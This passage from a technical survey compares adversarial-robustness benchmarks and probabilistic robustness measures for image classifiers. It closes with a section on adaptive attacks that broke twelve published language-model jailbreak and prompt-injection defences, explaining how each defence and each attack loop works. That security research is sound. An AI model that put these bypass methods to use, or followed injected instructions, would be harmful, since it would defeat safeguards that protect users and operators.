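Here $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the model's accuracy under attack at strength $\varepsilon_k$, and $\mathrm{ATA}$ is the accuracy of adversarially trained specialists at the same strength. For $L_\infty$ attacks on ImageNet-100, the specialists' accuracies at the six strengths were 84.6, 82.1, 76.2, 66.9, 40.1 and 12.9 per cent, totalling 362.8. A model with accuracies of 70, 60, 40, 20, 5 and 0 per cent, totalling 195, would have a UAR of about 54. The overall score, mUAR, was the mean UAR over six attacks, none of them $L_\infty$ or $L_2$.

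In that version, training against $L_2$ attacks raised mUAR from 14.0 for an undefended model to 50.7. Training against $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks together took twice the computing time and reached only 50.9. Up to a radius of 4/255, models trained against $L_\infty$ attacks of increasing radius improved both on $L_\infty$ attacks and on mUAR. From 8/255 upwards, they kept improving on $L_\infty$ attacks, but their mUAR fell. A developer who chose the training radius by the $L_\infty$ score would therefore have picked a model that was worse against the other attacks.

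The 2023 version dropped the ratio. Its score, UA2, is the plain mean of the accuracies under the eight attacks:

$$\mathrm{UA2}(f) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{A} \mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f).$$

Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable. The figures below are percentage accuracies from the 2023 version, for medium-strength attacks on ImageNet. The last row, for $L_\infty$ attacks, does not count towards UA2.

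| Attack | DINOv2 | ViT-base, $L_\infty$ training | ResNet-50, $L_2$ training | ResNet-50, $L_\infty$ training | ResNet-50, standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 14.3 | 52.6 | 39.7 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Elastic | 42.6 | 26.3 | 11.9 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| Wood | 39.7 | 47.2 | 19.4 | 23.9 | 6.3 |
| Glitch | 17.7 | 13.8 | 12.2 | 14.4 | 0.4 |
| Kaleidoscope | 46.2 | 8.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Pixel | 17.2 | 11.9 | 9.7 | 5.2 | 0.3 |
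| Snow | 14.2 | 27.1 | 15.4 | 15.6 | 0.1 |
| Gabor | 29.9 | 19.5 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| UA2 (mean of the eight) | 27.7 | 25.8 | 13.9 | 10.0 | 1.6 |
| $L_\infty$ | 15.3 | 57.1 | 34.1 | 38.9 | 0.0 |

Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that $L_2$ training is a better baseline than $L_\infty$ training for unforeseen attacks. The table supports this only weakly, because the whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the $L_\infty$-trained ResNet-50 averages 10.4 per cent and the $L_2$-trained one 10.2, so their order depends on which attacks the suite contains. The paper's results on CIFAR-10 are also mixed. With the ordinary training data, $L_2$ training led by 45.8 to 41.5 per cent, but with a training set of generated images a thousand times larger, $L_2$ scored 51.2 and $L_\infty$ 51.5. Random variation in the attacks has little effect, since repeating them from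 different starting points changed UA2 by only about 0.1 points.

First place on the benchmark is uncertain for the same reason. DINOv2, a large network pretrained on unlabelled images, with no adversarial training, leads the ViT-base model by 1.9 points, but without Kaleidoscope it would trail by about 3. Its measured accuracy may also be an overestimate. Under PGD with an $L_\infty$ limit, its accuracy was 15.3 per cent, but Auto-PGD with cross-entropy cut that to 0.8 per cent, and adding the targeted version cut it to zero. The same attacks lowered the accuracy of the $L_\infty$-trained ResNet-50 only from 38.9 to 33.8 per cent. All eight attacks in UA2 rely on PGD, so stronger versions of them might lower DINOv2's score much more than other models' scores.

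### MultiRobustBench

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 models on CIFAR-10 with nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks per model. Three types limit pixel changes by $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$, two warp the image (StAdv and elastic), one shifts its colours (ReColor), and two change its JPEG encoding. The ninth limits changes by LPIPS, which uses a trained neural network to measure how different two images look. The strengths go well beyond the usual limits. The largest $L_\infty$ radius is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the 8/255 common on RobustBench.

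The main measure is the competitiveness ratio (CR). Let $K$ be the set of attacks, with each combination of type and strength as a separate member. Dai and colleagues also include "no attack", which brings $K$ to 181 members. If $\mathrm{acc}(h,P)$ is the accuracy of model $h$ under attack $P$, and $\mathrm{acc}^*(P)$ is the best accuracy any model could have under $P$, the average and worst-case versions are

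$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}}(h) = \frac{100}{|K|}\sum_{P \in K}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}, \qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}}(h) = 100 \times \min_{P \in K}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}.$$

The best possible accuracy is unknown, so Dai and colleagues approximate it by training three copies of ResNet-18, a fairly small network, directly against $P$ and averaging their accuracies.

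MultiRobustBench argues that mUAR can still be biased by how hard each type of attack is. This is not obvious, because mUAR also divides by the accuracy specialists achieve on each type. The two scores differ more clearly in how they treat attack strengths. UAR adds up the accuracies over all strengths before dividing, so strengths at which specialists do badly have little effect on the score. CR divides first and gives every strength equal weight. If specialists keep 2 per cent accuracy at the highest strength, a model that keeps 1 per cent there gets a ratio of 50, the same as a model that keeps 40 per cent where specialists keep 80.

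The second measure, the stability constant (SC), concerns sudden drops in accuracy. Suppose a defence trained against $L_2$ attacks up to a radius of 0.50. It would be worrying if accuracy collapsed at 0.51, or under another type of attack that is no harder to withstand. Let $s(P)$ be the difficulty of an attack, measured as the error rate of the ResNet-18 networks trained against it, and let $K_{\text{learner}}$ be the attacks on which the defence trained, together with "no attack". Then

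$$L_\alpha(h) = \max_{\substack{P_1 \in K_{\text{learner}},\; P_2 \in K,\; P_1 \ne P_2 \\ |s(P_1)-s(P_2)| \le \alpha}} \frac{|\mathrm{acc}(h,P_1)-\mathrm{acc}(h,P_2)|}{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|}.$$

The constant is the largest ratio of the difference in accuracy to the difference in difficulty, across all pairs of a familiar attack and another attack of about the same difficulty. A lower constant is better. Dai and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 3 percentage points.

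Small changes in the specialists' error rates can change the constant greatly, because its denominator can be almost zero. Suppose a defence has 68 per cent accuracy under a familiar attack and 28 per cent under a new one, and the specialists' error rates are 30 and 31 per cent. The quotient is 40. If the second error rate were 30.1 per cent, a difference that retraining the specialists could easily produce, the quotient would be 400. The published constants are mostly in the hundreds or thousands. Lowering $\alpha$ to 1 point changed only one of them, so nearly all the maxima come from pairs of almost equal difficulty. The constant also depends on which attacks a defence trained on, and Dai and colleagues compare it only between models with the same training attacks. Among four models trained against $L_2$ attacks, it ranged from about 458 to 1,110.

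### Average and worst-case results

The best average score on MultiRobustBench was 67.76, from a model trained on a mixture of $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks, with extra data. The best worst-case score was 3.30, from a model trained on LPIPS attacks, with a penalty for giving very different outputs to different attacked versions of an image. The three models with the best worst-case scores ranked fourth to sixth by average score, and had the lowest accuracy on unattacked images of all 16 models.

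The leader's worst-case score of 3.30 means that some attack leaves the model with at most 3.3 per cent accuracy. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common categories, so a program that labelled every image "cat" would be right 10 per cent of the time under any attack and have a worst-case score of at least 10. A new network also guesses more or less at random and keeps about 10 per cent accuracy under every attack. In Dai and colleagues' runs with $L_\infty$ training, the worst-case score then dropped close to zero within the first 50 passes through the data, while the average score generally rose. A worst-case score this low therefore has to be read together with accuracy on unattacked images.

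Warping attacks caused much of the gap between average and worst-case scores. The best model against elastic attacks had an average competitiveness ratio of only 38.48 on them, and the best against StAdv had 50.35. When Dai and colleagues trained an LPIPS-defended model with a million extra synthetic images, its average score improved substantially but its worst-case score hardly changed, because that score depended mostly on elastic attacks. Larger networks, which often do better against attacks under a single norm, generally had lower competitiveness ratios than smaller ones.

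Because it tests so many attacks, the leaderboard uses only two attacks from AutoAttack for the three pixel norms and gives the attacker only 20 iterations for StAdv and ReColor. Some accuracies are therefore probably too high. If the reference accuracies stayed the same, stronger attacks could only lower the already poor worst-case scores.

### Three ways to combine the results

Suppose two defences face three attacks. The last row gives the accuracy of the best known model for each attack, and all accuracies are in per cent.

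| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean ratio to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 70 | 70 | 10 | 50.0 | 10 | 0.67 |
| Defence B | 50 | 50 | 45 | 48.3 | 45 | 0.73 |
| Best known | 80 | 75 | 50 | | | |

A has the higher mean, but B has the higher minimum and the higher mean ratio. A's ratios are 70/80, 70/75 and 10/50, or 0.875, 0.933 and 0.2. B's are 0.625, 0.667 and 0.9.

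Which defence is better depends on how often the attacker uses attack 3. A is 20 points better under each of the first two attacks and 35 points worse under the third. If attack 3 makes up a share $q$ of all attacks, A's expected lead is $20(1-q) - 35q$ points, which is positive when $q$ is below about 36 per cent.

The plain mean sets $q$ at one third, as if the attacker chose among the three types of attack at random with equal probability. That might suit a service that faces many unconnected attackers with different tools, though even then the three types are unlikely to be equally common. If a defender has records of past attacks, the observed shares are better weights, at least until the attackers notice which type works and switch to it.

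In this example, using the minimum means setting $q$ to 1, as if the attacker had found the type of attack that works best against this model and used it on every image. An attacker who can try a few attacks before choosing comes close to that. One who can choose a new attack for each image is stronger still, and the right score is then the per-input worst case that AutoAttack uses. The table shows only that this score is between 0 and 10 per cent for A and between 0 and 45 per cent for B. If the three attacks on B fail on mostly different images, B might be no better than A.

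Using the ratio amounts to a less natural assumption, that the attacker prefers attacks that are hard for every defence to withstand. Dividing by the best known accuracy affects the ranking in the same way as weighting each attack by one over that accuracy, and here the weights come to 27, 29 and 44 per cent. Dai and colleagues use the ratio to keep an attack that defeats every model from dragging down all the scores, so that the score reflects what the defence could have achieved. That helps a researcher choose which training method to develop further, but it is less useful for deciding whether to deploy a model, since an image that fools the model does the same damage whether or not a better one exists.

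The ranking can also depend on whether one divides before or after combining scores across attacks. Dividing each model's mean accuracy by the mean of the best accuracies gives 0.73 for A and 0.71 for B, so A ranks higher. This method always ranks models in the same order as the plain mean, because every model has the same denominator. When Dai and colleagues tried the corresponding change on their worst-case leaderboard, dividing each model's lowest accuracy by the lowest reference accuracy, the top three models stayed the same but their order reversed.

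A score relative to the best known model also depends on which other models have been tested. Suppose a new model keeps 75 per cent accuracy under attack 3, where the previous best was 50. A's ratio for that attack falls from 0.2 to 0.13 and B's from 0.9 to 0.6. The mean ratios become 0.65 for A and 0.63 for B, so A moves ahead although neither defence has changed. B's score falls further because its accuracy under attack 3 was close to the previous best. A overtakes B once the best accuracy under that attack exceeds about 68 per cent.

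MultiRobustBench avoids this problem by using the ResNet-18 networks as a fixed reference, so a new entry doesn't change the other scores. A strong enough model can get a ratio above 100 on some attacks. But the ranking then depends on how well the reference networks were trained against each type of attack. If training against elastic attacks went badly, for example, the reference accuracy for them would be too low, and those attacks would count for too much in the average.

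## Measuring how often random perturbations cause failure

A worst-case score counts an image as broken if a single permitted perturbation fools the classifier, even if almost no other perturbation does. An alternative is to measure how common such perturbations are. Choose a distribution $D$ of perturbations, such as uniform noise on every pixel within some radius. The probability of failure of a classifier $f$ at an image $x$ with correct label $y$ is then

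$$p(x) = \Pr_{\delta \sim D}\big[f(x+\delta) \neq y\big].$$

Suppose that random noise makes model A misclassify a certain image with probability 1 in 100, and model B with probability 1 in 1,000,000. Both models have an adversarial example, so a perfect attack would break both and give them the same worst-case score. Testing with random noise separates them clearly, because over 1,000 noisy copies of the image, A will make about 10 mistakes, while B has only a 0.1 per cent chance of making any.

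Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed measuring robustness by the probability that a random perturbation causes failure. They argue that some inputs will almost certainly fool a self-driving car's network, and the manufacturer still has to decide whether the network is safe enough to deploy. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) likewise argues that some risk is usually acceptable, so the aim should be to make a bad input sufficiently unlikely.

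### The cost of plain sampling

The obvious way to estimate $p(x)$ is to draw $N$ perturbations and count the failures. The standard error of this estimate, as a fraction of $p$, is about $1/\sqrt{pN}$. Reducing it to 10 per cent takes 10,000 samples for model A, 100 million for model B, and 100 billion if $p$ is one in a billion. These figures are for a single image. With only a million perturbations of B's image, there is a 37 per cent chance of finding no failures.

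Webb and colleagues report that 5 million samples took about an hour for a network with about 2 million parameters. At that rate, 100 million samples would take about 20 hours per image.

### Multi-level splitting

Webb and colleagues instead adapted multi-level splitting, a method from 1951 for estimating how often particles get through a barrier. According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), researchers have also used it to estimate how often self-driving software fails. The method needs a score for how close the classifier is to failing. Webb and colleagues use the gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct one,

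$$s(x+\delta) = \max_{i \neq y}\,(z_i - z_y),$$

which is negative while the classifier is right and reaches zero when it fails. Now choose rising levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$. A perturbation that reaches one level has also reached all the lower ones, so

$$p(x) = \Pr(s \ge L_1) \times \Pr(s \ge L_2 \mid s \ge L_1) \times \cdots \times \Pr(s \ge 0 \mid s \ge L_{K-1}).$$

If every factor is 0.1, six of them multiply to $10^{-6}$. Each factor is easy to estimate, because an event that happens one time in ten is common. With 10,000 samples, the procedure goes like this:

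1. Draw 10,000 perturbations from $D$, compute $s$ for each, and set $L_1$ at the value that the top 1,000 reach. The first factor is 0.1.
2. Discard the other 9,000, and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
3. Many of these are duplicates, so move each one by a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below $L_1$ or outside the permitted region. With enough steps, the samples spread out as if someone had drawn them from $D$ and kept only those above $L_1$.
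4. Compute $s$ again, set $L_2$ at the value that the new top 1,000 reach, and repeat.
5. Stop when the top 1,000 all have $s \ge 0$. The last factor is the share of samples that fail.

For model B, the levels might be $-9$, $-6$, $-4$, $-2.5$, $-1$ and $0$. If exactly 1,000 samples fail in the sixth round, the estimate is $0.1^6 = 10^{-6}$. If 3,000 fail, it is $0.1^5 \times 0.3$, or 3 in a million.

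Most of the computation goes into the small steps, since each requires a pass through the network. Webb and colleagues took 1,000 steps per sample at each level, which makes 10 million passes per level and 60 million for six levels. Plain sampling needs about 100 million for model B, so splitting saves only a modest amount there. It saves more when failures are rarer, because the number of levels grows only with the logarithm of $1/p$. For $p = 10^{-12}$, splitting needs about 120 million passes, while plain sampling needs about 100 trillion for similar precision.

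If no perturbation can fool the classifier, the levels rise slowly but never reach zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running product, which can only fall, drops below a chosen minimum $P_{\min}$, and they report a failure probability of zero.

The estimate is biased if the samples take too few steps to spread out. Photographs from CIFAR-10 needed more steps than handwritten digits, which have about a quarter as many pixel values. Webb and colleagues found that the estimates closely matched those from plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare the two. They could not make this comparison for rarer failures, though the estimates varied little between runs and stabilised as the number of steps increased.

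### Comparison with formal verification

A verifier can prove that a failure is impossible, but it does not measure how common possible failures are. Webb and colleagues compared verification with measuring how often failures occur, using a small six-input network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Of the 500 properties to check for this network, verification had already shown that 172 can be violated and the other 328 cannot.

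Splitting classified all 500 properties correctly. Plain sampling, with 10 billion samples per property, missed 8 of the 172 violations. By the rule of three, the probability of each missed violation is probably below about 3 in 10 billion. A typical run took 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with plain sampling.

When splitting gives a positive estimate, it also produces a violation that anyone can check, but an estimate of zero is only statistical evidence that none exists. The zero estimates were correct for all 328 properties here, but only the verifier's proofs could confirm that.

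A second experiment used a handwritten-digit classifier trained with a method that also certifies some images as robust. Webb and colleagues estimated $p(x)$ for 50 test images at several points during training. The share of images with an estimate of zero is an upper bound on the share that are truly robust, and the share certified is a lower bound. Computing the certificates needed too much memory at radii of 0.2 and 0.3, but splitting still worked. The splitting estimates showed that training for a radius of 0.1 also made failures rarer at 0.2, but after about 20 passes through the data, failures became more common at 0.3.

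### Between the average and the worst case

$p(x)$ counts failures and ignores how badly the classifier fails. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, measure the loss $\ell$ instead and combine its values over all perturbations with an $L^q$ norm:

$$\|\ell\|_q = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim D}\big[\ell(x+\delta)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

When $q = 1$, the norm is the average loss. As $q$ grows, the largest losses count for more, and in the limit the norm equals the worst-case loss. This $q$ is unrelated to the norm that limits the size of the perturbation.

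Suppose there are only three perturbations, all equally likely. Model A has losses of 1, 2 and 6 on them, and model B has a loss of 4 on each. For $q = 2$, A's norm is $\sqrt{(1+4+36)/3} = 3.70$. The other values are:

| | $q=1$ | $q=2$ | $q=3$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q\to\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.00 | 3.70 | 4.22 | 5.38 | 5.93 | 6 |
| Model B | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4 |

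A is better up to $q = 2$, and B is better from $q = 3$. Rice and colleagues found this kind of reversal on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures below are average losses over the test images, so lower is better.

| Training | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1{,}000$ | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
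| With random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The adversarially trained network has the highest average loss but by far the lowest worst-case loss. Its loss becomes the lowest somewhere between $q = 10$ and $q = 100$.

Plain sampling would have missed the change at $q = 100$. With 500 random perturbations per image, it rarely drew the ones with the highest losses, so it gave 0.717 for the noise-trained network and 0.743 for the adversarially trained one. Rice and colleagues obtained the figures in the table by path sampling, which starts with ordinary random perturbations and gradually favours those with higher losses, using the gradient to find them. The estimate is the geometric mean of the losses along the way.

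Even at $q = 1{,}000$, the standard network's loss is far below the 18.142 that PGD found, possibly because high losses occur in only a tiny share of the permitted region. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the permitted perturbations form a cube in 3,072 dimensions. A smaller cube with sides 80 per cent as long has only about $10^{-298}$ of the volume. If the loss were high only inside that smaller cube, the norm at $q = 1{,}000$ would be about half the peak loss, and random sampling would almost certainly miss the peak.

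### Robustness to most perturbations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, require robustness to all but a fraction $\rho$ of perturbations. Their score, ProbAcc($\rho$), is the share of test images with $p(x) \le \rho$. Two models with the same average $p(x)$ can have very different scores. Suppose one model fails on 1 per cent of the perturbations of every image, and another fails on every perturbation of one image in 100 and never on the rest. Both have an average $p(x)$ of 1 per cent, but with $\rho = 0.001$ the first has a ProbAcc of zero and the second 99 per cent.

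To train for this goal, Robey and colleagues draw random perturbations of each training image and minimise the average loss over the worst fraction $\rho$ of them. Financial analysts use the same quantity, called conditional value at risk (CVaR), to measure the average size of the worst losses on an investment. On CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of up to 8/255, the results were as follows, in per cent:

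| Training | No noise or attack | Under PGD | ProbAcc(0.1) | ProbAcc(0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38 | 1.25 | 86.35 | 79.17 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38 | 47.07 | 83.18 | 82.32 |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82 | 0.71 | 91.45 | 88.55 |

The new method scored 9.44 points higher than adversarial training on ordinary accuracy and 6.23 points higher on ProbAcc(0.01), but 46.36 points lower on accuracy under PGD. A network trained with it was about as easy to attack as one with no defence.

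Robey and colleagues also analyse a simple case that helps to explain this trade-off, in which a linear classifier separates two bell-shaped clouds of points in $d$ dimensions and the perturbations are uniform within a ball of radius $\varepsilon$. Requiring robustness to every perturbation reduces accuracy by an amount that does not vanish as $d$ grows. If any fixed fraction $\rho$ above zero can be ignored, the reduction shrinks towards zero in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. This is because a linear classifier is sensitive in only one direction. An attacker can move a point the full distance $\varepsilon$ in that direction, while a random perturbation typically moves it only about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{d}$ along it. With 3,072 dimensions, the attacker's change is about 55 times as large. Ignoring even a tiny fraction of perturbations therefore excludes nearly all those an attacker would use.

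### Whether the two rankings agree

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared adversarial training with methods that target random perturbations, using 229 models and seven datasets. Some of its results for one architecture on CIFAR-10 are below, in per cent. CVaR is the method of Robey and colleagues. AT-PR is a hybrid that searches for the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of other adversarial examples, and trains on it. PGD, CLP and ALP are forms of adversarial training.

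| Training | No noise or attack | AutoAttack | Correct under noise, radius 0.12 | ProbAcc(0.01), images classified correctly without noise | ProbAcc(0.01), all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85 | 0.00 | 47.07 | 89.82 | 85.2 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 0.00 | 70.48 | 94.90 | 89.4 |
| CVaR | 89.91 | 0.00 | 68.27 | 92.56 | 83.2 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 44.01 | 95.46 | 98.24 | 84.8 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 46.34 | 94.85 | 98.01 | 82.2 |
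| CLP | 81.47 | 49.05 | 94.54 | 97.88 | 79.7 |
| ALP | 73.98 | 48.41 | 93.24 | 97.85 | 72.4 |

The first four columns of results come from the benchmark. In them, adversarial training beats the noise-based methods under both attack and noise, but not in ordinary accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally provides robustness to random noise "for free". The rankings under attack and under noise agree between broad groups of methods, but they are nearly opposite among the four methods in the lower half of the table, where AT-PR does worst under AutoAttack and best under noise.

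This conclusion also conflicts with Robey and colleagues' result that their method beats adversarial training on ProbAcc(0.01), mostly because the denominators differ. *PRBench* leaves out images that the model already gets wrong without noise, while Robey and colleagues include them. The last column above converts ProbAcc to cover all images by multiplying it by ordinary accuracy, which assumes that noise almost never corrects a wrong answer. On this basis, plain noise training comes first, and CVaR moves slightly ahead of PGD. The reverse conversion changes Robey and colleagues' ranking too, putting PGD training ahead of their method. PGD training keeps 97.6 per cent of the images it gets right without noise, and their method keeps 94.4 per cent.

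*PRBench* defends leaving out misclassified images by arguing that a model which stays wrong under noise is not robust in any useful sense. That is true, but Robey and colleagues' published formula requires the correct label, so it already counts such an image as a failure, as does robust accuracy. Leaving these images out favours models that get fewer images right, such as ALP, whose score of 97.85 per cent excludes a quarter of the test set. For someone choosing a model to deploy, the score over all images is more informative, unless the score over correctly classified images is reported alongside ordinary accuracy.

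The benchmark draws only 100 perturbations per image, so it cannot reliably distinguish between small failure rates. The model at the start of this section that fails one time in 100 has a 37 per cent chance of passing all 100 draws, which would make it look the same as the one that fails one time in a million. An image with a true failure rate of 2 per cent has about a 40 per cent chance of failing no more than once, in which case it counts as robust at $\rho = 0.01$.

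The rankings differ more sharply in Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*. Their method generates adversarial examples with some randomness and gives less weight in training to those with the highest losses. It did best of the methods compared at every level of noise, on two architectures and two datasets. It also had the lowest accuracy under PGD of all the methods that train on multi-step attacks. With the smaller network on CIFAR-10, it kept 80.62 per cent of its correct answers under the strongest noise, against 78.29 for a method called MART, but its accuracy under PGD was only 32.53 per cent, against MART's 51.30.

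### Attackers, accidents and the choice of noise

All these measures are open to the objection that an attacker does not pick perturbations at random. Robey and colleagues' network withstands at least 99 per cent of random perturbations on 88.55 per cent of the images, but an attacker using the gradient can fool it on nearly all of them. Webb and colleagues concede that, against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are. The failures might even have probability zero under $D$, for instance if they all lie on a thin surface, and then no amount of sampling would find them.

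They reply that in many applications bad inputs arise by chance. Sensor noise in a camera, for example, isn't chosen to exploit the classifier's weak points, so a worst-case score can be needlessly pessimistic for that kind of risk. $p(x)$ also suits an attacker who tries random perturbations without using failed attempts to guide the next ones. Such an attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average, or 100 against model A and a million against model B. If the system blocks anyone after 1,000 attempts, B is fairly safe and A is not. A similar calculation applies to people who repeatedly try random variations of a prompt on a language model.

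However, few attackers are completely blind. Square Attack, for example, uses the classifier's scores to decide which random changes to keep. With such scores, multi-level splitting can find a failure whose probability is $10^{-12}$ in about 120 million passes, while a blind search would need a trillion on average.

Even when perturbations are accidental, how often they cause failure depends on the distribution they are drawn from. *PRBench* tested five networks with three kinds of noise at a radius of 0.12. The table gives the percentage of noisy images that each network classified correctly, counting only images it classified correctly without noise.

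| Training | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.07 | 30.60 | 29.79 |
| Uniform noise | 70.48 | 49.32 | 48.09 |
| Gaussian noise | 85.32 | 70.46 | 69.42 |
| Laplace noise | 84.40 | 66.42 | 65.16 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 94.85 | 91.54 | 91.29 |

The order is the same in every column, but the failure rates differ. The network trained on uniform noise fails on about 30 per cent of images with uniform noise and about 52 per cent with Laplace noise. The radius also matters. At 0.03, all five networks are right at least 96 per cent of the time, and training with Laplace noise is very slightly better than training with Gaussian noise.

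All three kinds of noise look like static, whereas a tilted camera or a dirty lens changes many neighbouring pixels together. Rice and colleagues also tested random flips, small rotations, rescaling and cropping. Training on these transformations cut the average loss under them from 0.450 to 0.191 and the highest loss found from 5.625 to 2.021, an improvement that tests using only random pixel noise would not have measured.

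When several kinds of noise occur together, which model is better can depend on their proportions, just as it can depend on the proportions of different attacks. A developer can estimate the proportions of each kind of noise from the records of the cameras in use.

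## Twelve published language-model defences attacked again

Language models have no equivalent of AutoAttack. Researchers proposing defences have mostly tested them on fixed lists of jailbreaks and injections that worked on earlier models, or with general-purpose attacks not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues argue that this ignores the lessons of repeated failures in image defences. In 2025 they attacked twelve published defences again and fully or substantially broke all of them. Zhan and colleagues had earlier exceeded a 50 per cent attack success rate on eight injection defences, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

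Nasr and colleagues picked the twelve to cover a wide range of techniques. Three change the prompt. Spotlighting marks off parts of the text so that the model can tell trusted instructions from outside material, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material, and RPO adds text optimised to resist known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate classifiers that block text they label as dangerous.

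The remaining two rely on something the attacker doesn't know. Data Sentinel prompts a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails. MELON runs an AI agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise. If the agent takes the same action both times, such as sending the same email, the instruction probably came from an injection.

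The twelve do not include defences such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside material. An injection can't change such a plan, so the attacks could not have succeeded in most of the chosen test cases. These defences suit only a limited set of tasks, but on those tasks they may be much more robust than any of the twelve.

### One loop, four kinds of attacker

All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how close each comes to succeeding, keeps the most promising ones and uses them to produce the next batch.

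The gradient version computes which word fragments to replace, roughly as PGD does with pixels. Such attacks are still unreliable on text, and Nasr and colleagues used this one only against RPO. In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacker is a language model. It makes five attempts per session, seeing the response and score after each, and has 32 sessions on each case. Training adjusts the attacker so that high-scoring attempts become more likely.

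The search version leaves the attacking model unchanged and gives it a pool of past attempts to rewrite. A second model grades every attempt from 1 to 10, because recording only success or failure would give the search no guidance until an attempt succeeded. The search could query the defended system up to 800 times per case.

The human attackers took part in an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Its 40 challenges came from AgentDojo. Participants could see what the agent did with each text they submitted, and shorter successful texts earned more points. At least one participant succeeded in every challenge.

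For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. Some results for the automated attacks are below.

| Defence | Test set | Automated attack | Earlier result | Adaptive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | AgentDojo | Search | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | AgentDojo | Search | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | AgentDojo | Search | 2% | 96% |
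| PIGuard | AgentDojo | Search | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | AgentDojo | Search | 0% | 89% |
| Data Sentinel | OpenPromptInjection | Reinforcement learning | near 0% | over 80% |

The PIGuard and MELON figures are for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In OpenPromptInjection, the user gives the model an ordinary text task, such as spotting spam, and the attacker tries to make it do a different one. Data Sentinel's adaptive result is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, so it isn't strictly an ASR. On HarmBench, the reinforcement-learning attack reached 98 per cent against RPO and 100 per cent against Circuit Breakers, and the gradient attack reached 96 per cent against RPO. StruQ failed in every case tested.

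Spotlighting's best result was mostly due to the model it protected. In the detailed figures, its static ASR of 1 per cent appears only with MetaSecAlign, which already had a static ASR of 5 per cent without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the ASR from 30 to 28 per cent under static attack and from 100 to 99 per cent under the search.

### Why these results do not rank the defences

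Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures may not be comparable across defences, and say that comparing defences was not their goal. They tested each defence with the procedure from its original paper, so the benchmarks and attacks differ. For example, RPO's 98 per cent figure is for jailbreaks, while PIGuard's 71 per cent is for prompt injections.

The results do support the conclusion that the defences are not robust, because a single permitted attack that works on most cases is enough to refute a claim of near-zero ASR. The threat model here is generous. It gives the attacker a lot of computing power, and the search also saw the filters' confidence scores, which a real attacker might not. (Whether a defence deserves credit for making attacks expensive is a separate question.)

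To conclude that one defence is better than another, we also need to know that the attacks came about equally close to the worst case for both. Seven of the defences faced the search attack on the same 80 AgentDojo cases. The last column of the table gives the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the agent completed, and the other columns give ASRs. Protect AI's figures exclude some cases in which its redactions made the attacker's goal impossible.

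| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, search | Llama-3.3 70B, search | Utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 100% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 99% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 94% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 82% | 59% |
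| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 95% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 61% | 39% |

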